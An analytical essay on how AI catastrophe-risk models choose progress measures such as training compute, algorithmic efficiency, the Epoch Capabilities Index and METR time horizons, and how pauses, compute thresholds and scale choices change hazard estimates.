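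Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, which by itself would reduce state hazard, but here weaker safeguards outweigh that effect. The slower world reaches A = 10 after 99 years and the faster world after 3.6. The faster world crosses that level about 65 times as quickly, but its safeguards have had much less time to improve, so its hazard rate there is 464 times as high. Over a small step past A = 10, it therefore accumulates about seven times as much hazard.

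Relabelling A cannot fix a model that leaves out x. How much x matters depends on what A covers. A measure of all technology already includes many of the safeguards, while a measure of the compute used to train AI models includes almost none. The narrower the measure, the less confidently we can apply a result about faster growth in A to it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast this example with their policy model, in which a richer society gives up more consumption for safety, so acceleration brings forward better protection as well as new dangers. But A in that model is an economic quantity. An analyst who replaced it with training compute would also have to assume that more compute promptly makes society richer, because compute that has not yet raised anyone's income gives society no new reason to spend on safety.

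### Policies that slow one measure and leave others moving

A measure that merely correlates with the danger is enough for a forecast that assumes no intervention, but not for advice about an intervention, because policies act on particular quantities and changing one that only correlates with the danger may not reduce it.

During the pause in Gan's model, capability stands still while compute quadruples in a year. By Gan's equations, a company with that much compute on the unregulated path has a state hazard of about 0.018 a month. The paused company still has its original AI, whose state hazard is at most 0.0024 a month. By the end of the year, an analyst who had matched hazard to compute on the unregulated path would therefore overstate the danger of waiting by a factor of at least seven.

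Once development resumes, the extra compute lets the company cross later levels faster than it otherwise would have, so a 12-month pause at the start delays the end of the period by only 5.2 months. Assuming that safety research achieves nothing, Gan calculates that waiting adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and the faster crossing afterwards removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. An analyst who treated the pause as extra time inserted into an otherwise unchanged path would count only the 0.028 and conclude that the pause raised the risk.

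A pause does not always reduce risk. Gan finds that a pause starting after month 12.8 raises it, because by then the AI in use is too dangerous to keep for another year. Gan also assumes that ζ for step hazard is 1. If it were higher, the rush after a pause would be more dangerous and could cancel the benefit. This worry, often called a compute overhang, again depends on two measures separating, since compute builds up during the pause while capability does not.

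Slowing down has a similar complication to stopping. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a company that halves the share of its compute devoted to research on stronger systems. With a research elasticity of one half, this cuts the pace at a given capability and date to 71 percent of what it would have been. If total compute were constant, the end of the period would come 7.5 months late. The delay is only 4.1 months because the slowed company has more compute by the time it reaches the later levels.

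"Half speed" could describe two different policies. If safety research gives the same protection at each capability level, halving the speed at which capability rises increases the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent. On the same assumption, halving the research share raises state hazard by only about 14 percent and the probability of catastrophe to about 77 percent. Someone who heard that a government had "halved AI research" and put half speed into the formula would therefore predict an increase of 12.5 percentage points instead of about 2.

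A measure can also rank policies in the wrong order. One rule in Gan's scenario sets minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which leaves 7.7 percent for research on stronger systems instead of 50 percent. Another makes researchers use AI models from 21 months earlier but does not limit their compute. Measured by research compute, only the first rule is a restriction, and a severe one. Yet both can delay capability milestones by up to about a year, and if safety research achieves nothing, the first raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the second by 16.8. The second rule does more harm in that case because its delays come late, when the AI in use is most dangerous.

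### A test for progress variables

These cases suggest testing whether a candidate measure keeps a stable relation to hazard across years, actors and policies. Two situations with the same value of the measure should have the same hazard rate or, where step hazard is present, the same hazard rate at the same speed of progress. The relation can be steeply curved, since relabelling the measure can straighten the curve.

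Training compute fails as a measure for comparing different years, as the illustration with improving algorithms shows, and for comparing different actors, as the smaller developer shows. Installed compute fails for comparing policies in Gan's pause. Calendar time, which Davidson used as one of the progress variables for forecasting AGI, also does badly at comparing policies, because the date advances whatever a government does to AI.

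Gan's capability index does better, partly because Gan assumes that the underlying hazard at each level is fixed, but it passes the test only in combination with a second variable, the stock of safety knowledge. Two companies could have equally capable AI after a year in which one spent 5 percent of its compute on safety research and the other spent 25 percent. At Gan's fitted productivity, the second company's hazard would be only about half the first's. A model may therefore need a second variable however carefully its capability measure is chosen.

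Analysts can't run the test directly, because nobody can observe the hazard rate of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. They can check whether systems with equal values of a measure have similar dangerous abilities, or cause lesser harms at similar rates. These checks are most useful in unusual cases, such as a company that fell behind and caught up, or a country whose supply of chips suddenly shrank. A long run of data from leading companies on a steady trend will make almost any rising measure look stable, but a pause or a limit on compute would break that trend.

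## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Although training compute fails this test, regulators have written it into law, mostly for practical reasons.

### A first filter for regulators

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the best measure available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The company that supplies the computers can confirm the figure without revealing the developer's methods. A developer cannot easily game the measure, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small developers. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written jointly with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, adds that compute can be compared across organizations.

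More compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more people rely on it, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk because this link is indirect. They want to use it only as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would get closer scrutiny, and capability tests would then determine which safeguards it needs. They also accept that capability tests and effective compute track risk more closely, but both measures are much harder to obtain.

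The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That order is no longer in force, but the California law described earlier uses the same threshold.

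Training compute is easier to use as a filter than as the measure of progress in a hazard model. A filter works as long as the dangerous models are above the threshold, and a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. For a hazard model, modelers also need to know how much more dangerous models become when compute rises tenfold, and whether the answer will be the same in two years.

### How fast compute is growing

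The compute used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold. Across AI models generally, Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4× a year since 2010.

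Even this fairly narrow interval widens quickly when extrapolated. Five more years of growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 at the low end and 7,800 at the high end. The recent part of the trend is also less certain than the interval suggests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce.

There are two reasons to expect slower growth. First, developers have been lengthening training runs by a factor of 1.4 a year, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of 5× a year would drop to about 3.6×. Second, the leading companies have been expanding their computing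 capacity faster than the world's total supply of AI chips has grown. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on how fast manufacturers can increase production. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5× a year.

These figures describe single training runs, whereas *Agreements Have a Clock* gives fourfold yearly growth for all the compute a company has installed.

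### Estimating the compute that better methods save

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers infer it from how much better models have become than their compute alone would explain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start with a capability score for each model, fitted to its results on many benchmarks, and assume that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

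Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods, including its data. Compute and methods have improved together, so Ho and colleagues estimate k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k is 0.168.

With k fixed, the calculated value of b for frontier models rises by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would need about 6 times as much (e^(0.297/0.168)). The compute needed to reach a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

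Small errors in k have large effects on the estimated efficiency gain because k is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. A lower k implies that compute helps less and that better algorithms account for more of the progress. Across all three families, including statistical error, the estimates range from 1× a year, which means no gain, to 50×.

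The older estimate of about 3× a year, which many forecasts still use, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covered models from 2012 to 2023. Several newer estimates measure slightly different things. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use time horizons instead of benchmark scores. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines three estimates for training with one for the compute needed to run a finished model. In a February 2026 essay, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a personal best guess that also covers post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data.

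| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and Ho's is a personal 80 percent interval. Still, compute growth is known to within a factor of about 1.5, while credible estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten or more.

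### Gains that appear only at scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number that applies to small and large models alike. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new components. Most of the newer components saved little compute, and together they saved less than 10×. The big saving came from replacing LSTMs, the standard design for language models until about 2017, with Transformers, the design behind today's models, and it grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the factor is in the hundreds.

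A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divided compute between larger models and more data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the changes they studied reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that reduction. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total reduction could be as little as 20×.

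A sceptical blog post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, explains why this can mislead. If everyone had switched to Transformers in 2018 and nobody had improved an algorithm afterwards, the advantage over LSTMs would still have grown as models grew, perhaps tenfold by 2025. The usual method would record this as a tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the algorithms had not changed. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern models whose efficiency grows by 63 percent a year measured against LSTMs but does not grow measured against ordinary Transformers.

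The difference matters most to a hazard model when it is used to estimate how soon a given ability will require little compute. In the imaginary world above, an ability that needed 10^24 FLOP in 2020 would still need 10^24 in 2025. An analyst who took the measured efficiency gain at face value would expect it to need several times less.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. The experiments were tiny, and Ho notes in the February essay that applying them to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. They also did not test improvements in data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress. Training a model to some fixed levels of ability has clearly become cheaper. The same blog post cites nanochat, a small open project that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2.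 Cheaper hardware explains roughly a factor of 6, which leaves a factor of about 100 over seven years, or 1.9× a year.

### Multiplying the two together

The idea of effective compute goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. This combined a 300,000-fold increase in raw compute with a 25-fold gain from better algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) put growth in effective compute at about 10× a year, which it called conservative. That figure is the product of cheaper hardware (1.5×), higher spending (2.5×) and better algorithms, which implies a factor of about 2.7× for algorithms.

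With compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year and 225× over two years. The table shows how that figure changes under other efficiency estimates. The last column assumes, for illustration, a hazard rate that starts at 0.1 percent a year and stays proportional to effective compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over two years | Probability of catastrophe within two years |
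|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5× | 25× | 1.5% |
| 2× | 10× | 100× | 4.2% |
| 3× | 15× | 225× | 7.9% |
| 10× | 50× | 2,500× | 47% |
| 50× | 250× | 62,500× | over 99.9% |

The rows from 2× to 50× span Ho's 80 percent interval, and the risk in them ranges from modest to nearly certain. A hazard rate proportional to effective compute is therefore almost useless for forecasting until someone measures efficiency much better. If each tenfold increase in effective compute instead carried a fixed step hazard of 0.01, the same interval would give probabilities from 2.0 to 4.7 percent. Total hazard would then grow with the logarithm of effective compute, so uncertainty about efficiency would no longer dominate the result.

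The product has a deeper problem if efficiency depends on scale. It implies that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable, so that progress in one continues when the other stops. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which this fails:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms, which improves capability only up to the scale of the training run. As long as A is larger than T, capability equals T². If compute grows 5× a year, capability grows 25× a year, and the usual method attributes the extra factor of 5 to algorithms. If compute then stops growing, the usual method predicts that capability will keep growing 5× a year, but in this model it stops growing too, however many new ideas researchers have.

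Efficiency also differs between tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best benchmark scores that models reached for a given amount of initial training compute. They fitted the relation on earlier models and checked it against later ones. The relation held up well on four of six benchmarks, but the attainable score in mathematical reasoning kept rising. An efficiency figure drawn from mathematics would therefore overstate progress on the more stable tasks. The 2020 paper includes a similar caveat, that its factor of 25 might not represent AI in general. None of these estimates isolates the dangerous tasks, which are the ones relevant to hazard.

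Analysts can also count the same improvement twice. In an example from the blog post, a company buys more chips but has trouble connecting them, so the share of their capacity in use falls from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. The company might reasonably call this a 1.5× gain from better algorithms. But an outside analyst who estimates compute from the number of chips has already assumed the usual 60 percent, so multiplying by 1.5 would count the gain again.

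### What the count leaves out

Deciding what to count as training compute is harder than it was a few years ago. When the EU drafted its AI Act, initial training (pre-training) accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the total, and Heim and Koessler recommended ignoring the rest. Epoch AI's 2025 article raises three issues with the count.

A simple sum of training operations counts them all equally, but some add far more ability than others. Reasoning training, for example, teaches a model to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of OpenAI's o1 that was probably made by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o, with less than 10 percent more compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard mathematics problems. Epoch estimates that the same extra compute would have achieved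 almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training.

Other computation contributes to a model without being counted in its training total. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and rules typically count only the small model's training. A small model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could fall below the EU threshold even if the large one took 5 × 10^25. Developers also use AI to write training data and to grade a model's attempts during training. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the US order left it out.

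Finally, the count excludes what an operator adds after training, such as more compute for each answer, a web browser or a programming environment. An existing system can therefore become more dangerous while its training compute stays the same. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5× to 20× increase in training compute.

Epoch does not conclude that regulators should drop compute. The developers that spend the most on it will probably still build the most capable systems, so a threshold can catch those systems. This supports using compute as a filter but does little to justify using it in a hazard formula, where the missing factor of 5 to 20 would carry over directly into the hazard rate.

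### The frontier and the cheapest capable system

Better algorithms let the leading developers build stronger systems and let everyone else match older systems at lower cost. Which effect matters more depends on the kind of catastrophe.

For misuse, suppose that some ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, currently requires a $100 million training run. If efficiency improves by 3× a year and computing power per dollar by 1.5×, the price falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, to about $5 million after two years and $240,000 after four. Many more groups could then afford the same ability, and each adds some chance that someone will use it. The hazard therefore depends on the price of the cheapest system that is capable enough. Ho warns that novices could afford to train such models themselves soon after the frontier reaches this level.

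Loss of control, by contrast, would involve a system too capable for its developers to supervise. Such a system will most likely appear first at the frontier, where effective compute grows by 15× a year on the same figures, and one may be enough to cause a catastrophe. The price of older abilities therefore has little bearing on this hazard.

A policy can slow growth at the frontier without slowing the fall in the price of the dangerous ability. If the leading companies stopped increasing their training compute, growth at the frontier would fall from 15× to 3× a year, but the price would keep falling by 4.5× a year as long as research on algorithms continued at the same pace. A model with a single progress variable can't represent this difference, so it would show the policy as either working or failing against both hazards.

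The division is imperfect, because a government could misuse a frontier system and a careless operator could lose control of a weaker one. Training cost also matters less if a capable model is published or stolen, since others can then use it without paying to train their own. The misuse hazard then jumps on the day of the release or theft, and that jump could not be predicted from trends in compute.

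Compute thresholds also become less effective as training requires less compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates of efficiency growth from 3× to 60× a year, describes two stages. At first, dangerous models fall below the threshold, and regulators have to lower it. Later, developers can train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors. The machine in the first section would need more than 3,000 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for the same ability falls by 3× a year, that machine could train an equally capable model in one year after about seven years of progress. That point would come after three and a half years at 10× a year, and after about eleven at the 2.1× that Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

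However, there are also reasons to raise the threshold instead of lowering it. Heim and Koessler note that as computing gets cheaper, more small developers exceed any fixed threshold, which makes oversight more expensive. Regulators may also learn that models just above the threshold are harmless. A threshold low enough to catch the cheapest dangerous system could therefore be far too low for supervising the frontier.

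### If compute growth slows

In the example of companies that stop increasing their compute, efficiency carried on at 3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues question that assumption. In their model, compute drives algorithmic progress too, because researchers need it to test ideas. The model has two equations:

time horizon = F(efficiency × training compute)

speed at which efficiency rises ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (experimental compute)^λ

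The time horizons come from METR, which evaluates AI systems. In the second equation, β reflects how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out, and λ is the payoff from more experiments. Researchers' time does not appear because the model assumes that compute is the bottleneck.

When experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation makes efficiency settle into steady growth as well, at λ/β times the rate for compute. If training and experiments take constant shares of the total, effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) times the rate for total compute. Whitfill and colleagues add the observation that both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This can be true only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produced about the same percentage increase in the time horizon. Calling that ratio γ gives

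growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, time-horizon growth does too. A horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models differ in compute but share algorithms. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it rests on two families.

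They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems with a 50 percent time horizon of one month arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For a success rate of 80 percent, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them takes place after growth slows. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

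If compute growth halves in this model, efficiency growth eventually falls from 3× a year to about 1.7×, so dangerous abilities take longer to become cheap, as well as longer to appear at the frontier. This applies only if experiments slow down along with training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took just 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. A legal limit on the size of a training run would leave most of that compute free for finding better algorithms.

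The forecast is fairly robust to some of its simplifications. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers' labour to the model, halving the growth of compute cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The forecast would fail if AI systems could do enough of the research to keep progress accelerating without more compute, which the model assumes they cannot. This acceleration happens in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli cautions that the figure is not a probability, and the simulations leave out the shortage of experimental compute on which Whitfill and colleagues rely. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback from AI to research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They calculate that each additional point on Epoch's capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The recent increase per point is at most about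 9 percent, though it is rising.

The link between compute and capabilities may already be weakening. Ho observes in the February essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and suspects better data was the reason. Average compute growth of 5× a year since 2020 can hide such a lull. If better data or reasoning training can keep improving capabilities without more compute, a compute slowdown would delay both frontier progress and the cheapest dangerous system by less than Whitfill and colleagues project.

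## What the units of a capability score mean

Measuring abilities directly removes the need to guess how much capability a given amount of compute produces. But while compute can be counted in operations, capability has no natural unit, so anyone who builds a capability score has to choose what one more point means. Someone who uses that score in a hazard model can adopt the choice without noticing.

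### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale only ranks things. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on how people measure AI progress, gives the example of a maths test. A student who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 percent better.

On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a quantity has doubled.

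If danger rises with capability, an ordinal score lets a modeller say that a new system is at least as dangerous as one that scored lower. An interval scale lets the modeller say that capability is rising at a constant rate. The modeller needs a ratio scale to say that capability has doubled or that the hazard rate is proportional to it. Both analysts at the start assumed proportionality. Operations and hours are measured on ratio scales, but that does not make either one a ratio scale of capability or danger.

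### From benchmark scores to an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for combining benchmarks. Its central equation is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

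Lewis works through a conversion with a slope of α = 1. A model that scores 88 percent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) = 0.88. A model that scores 27 percent is 1 unit below it, because σ(−1) = 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them only 1.5 units apart.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by looking for the values that best reproduced those scores. Because many models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

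The zero and the unit size of the capability scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted benchmark scores unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

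A hazard rate proportional to the index would be meaningless, because the index's zero is arbitrary. On the published scale, GPT-5 would be 15 percent more dangerous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the original scale, it would be 35 or 46 percent more dangerous, depending on the version of Claude. A hazard rate of the form c × e^(kC), where C is the index, avoids this problem because it grows by a fixed factor with every point. Moving the zero changes only c, and resizing the unit changes only k.

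Epoch AI treats the index as an interval scale. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index.

### From success rates to hours

METR's time horizon comes from a similar curve. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, estimated the rest, and ran each AI model about eight times on each task. For each model they then fitted

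probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The equation has the same form as Epoch AI's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

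Kwa and colleagues found that models' horizons at 80 percent success were roughly a fifth as long as those at 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent would succeed on about 80 percent of 24-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetrical, on about 20 percent of ten-hour tasks. As Thomas Kwa explains in a note for METR (2026), the two hours describe an amount of human labour, which the model may complete in minutes, rather than how long the model can work on its own.

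### Lewis's argument

Lewis argues that neither scale can measure the size of an advance in AI. The premise is that claims about the pace of progress need at least an interval scale. If one point can represent a small improvement on one part of the scale and a huge one on another, a steady rise in the score does not show steady progress.

Lewis says the intervals in the ECI come from the assumed curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes a gain from 88 to 95 percent worth 0.95 units and a gain from 50 to 57 percent worth only 0.28. If capability instead rose in a straight line with the score, the two gains would be equal. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100 percent, and that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve. Lewis accepts that switching between reasonable curves would leave the broad trend much the same and mostly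 change the size of particular gaps between models.

People design benchmarks to tell current and near-future models apart. If each new benchmark picks up finer differences than the last, small advances could look as large as earlier ones, which would hide a slowdown in progress. The fitting method can separate real progress from this change in benchmarks, but only by also assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Without that assumption, the data give only a ranking. Lewis suspects that a shift toward reasoning benchmarks explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024.

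The last premise is that the time horizon is roughly an exponential function of the raw score. The horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points on METR's task suite. Lewis suggests that this has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder. Someone who can answer a multiplication question from memory might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. Few people would say that the two people's mathematical abilities differ by as large a factor as their times on the exam question.

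If so, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours can be two drawings of the same data. Ho and colleagues provide a conversion, which fits the models they had both measures for fairly well (R² = 0.85):

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, a horizon of about 4 minutes. The high-effort version of o1-mini, at 2.16, gets 30 minutes, and GPT-5 gets 181. So o1-mini is 53 percent of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the index, but only 15 percent of the way in minutes. Similarly, when Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that conversion rate, growth is linear in points but exponential in hours, with about 2.8 doublings a year.

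Lewis gives the example of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, whose time horizons METR put at 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, the update would have added 426 minutes of capability, more than all earlier AI research put together. Measured in doublings, the update added only 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds, and Opus 4.5.

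The 719-minute figure is fragile. METR (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 431 minutes without the publicly available tasks. But the argument does not depend on this pair of models. When a quantity grows exponentially, its gain over any period longer than one doubling time exceeds its value at the start of that period.

The example relies on an intuition about capability that may not apply to danger. It sounds absurd that one update could add more capability than the whole history of AI, but it could add more danger if the new system can do serious harm and earlier ones could do little. The hazard rate could therefore still be proportional to the time horizon, but supporting that claim requires evidence about harm, which an exponential curve in hours does not provide.

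### Is an hour of human work a real unit?

One reply to Lewis is that the time horizon, unlike the ECI, has a true zero and a familiar unit. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. A company or government learns more from a forecast that AI will complete month-long projects than from a forecast that the ECI will reach 170.

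The unit depends on which humans METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. A model with a ten-hour horizon measured against contractors might have a horizon of only one or two hours measured against maintainers. The choice of group matters less for estimates of growth, because if one group takes ten times as long on every task, every horizon is ten times as long and the doubling time stays the same.

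A more serious problem is that METR's equation assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming it, and their versions predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the standard approach did.

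Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If hazard follows the underlying ability, a model that adds a fixed amount of hazard each time the horizon doubles will assign too much of it to the 2-to-30-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't use hours as a unit. After rescaling, this score matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), better than their own improved horizons did. They conclude that METR's chart may be measuring this kind of ability and labeling it in hours.

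Human time also stops being a useful unit beyond a certain level of capability. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should continue the pattern. The unit hardly makes sense for some achievements. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. In a 2026 review of capability metrics, METR notes that some comparisons with humans become undefined or uninformative once an AI does at least as well at every level of spending. Cost ratios can still work, such as how many times more a person would cost for the same result. The limits of human comparisons are a problem for models of loss of control, where much of the danger may come from systems that outperform people at almost everything.

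### How far rankings can go

Another reply is that Lewis's doubts don't affect rankings. Replacing minutes with their logarithm, or stretching part of the ECI scale, never changes which of two models scored higher. Rankings are enough for a regulatory filter. If testers decide that a model needs strict safeguards, a regulator can require them for every model that ranks above it.

A ranking of models by capability is not enough for adding up hazard. Suppose a model has been in wide use for a year, and an analyst is confident its hazard rate is below 0.1 percent a year. Weaker models in similar use should also be below 0.1 percent. But the ranking gives no upper limit for a stronger model, whose hazard rate could be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, and a forecast of future danger is mostly about stronger models.

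Counting ranks doesn't help either. Lewis imagines a company with a far more capable model than anyone else's. If it releases the model in one step, the top of the ranking moves up by one place. If it releases a hundred small improvements on the way, the top moves up a hundred places, though the final model is the same.

Rescaling a finished score doesn't change how models rank, but the method used to fit the score can. When METR edited Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon, the headline measure, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited record was strictly better. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length, but the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

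### Could danger supply the unit?

A hazard model may not need a unit of capability. It has to specify how dangerous AI is at each score, and, as with relabelling, the shape of the hazard function can correct for uneven intervals between scores. This reply seems right to me in principle for levels of capability the world has already reached, but it depends on observing the hazard at those levels, which no one can do.

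It is much weaker for levels nobody has reached. Suppose the hazard rate were 0.1 percent a year at a horizon of one hour and 0.2 percent at four hours. A straight line in hours and a straight line in doublings both pass through these points.

| Time horizon | Hazard rate, straight line in hours | Hazard rate, straight line in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10% a year | 0.10% a year |
| 2 hours | 0.13% a year | 0.15% a year |
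| 4 hours | 0.20% a year | 0.20% a year |
| 64 hours | 2.2% a year | 0.4% a year |

The lines nearly agree between the known points but differ by a factor of more than five at 64 hours. The data don't show which line is correct, so the estimate at 64 hours depends on the analyst's choice of unit. Lewis's problem therefore recurs wherever the model has to extrapolate.

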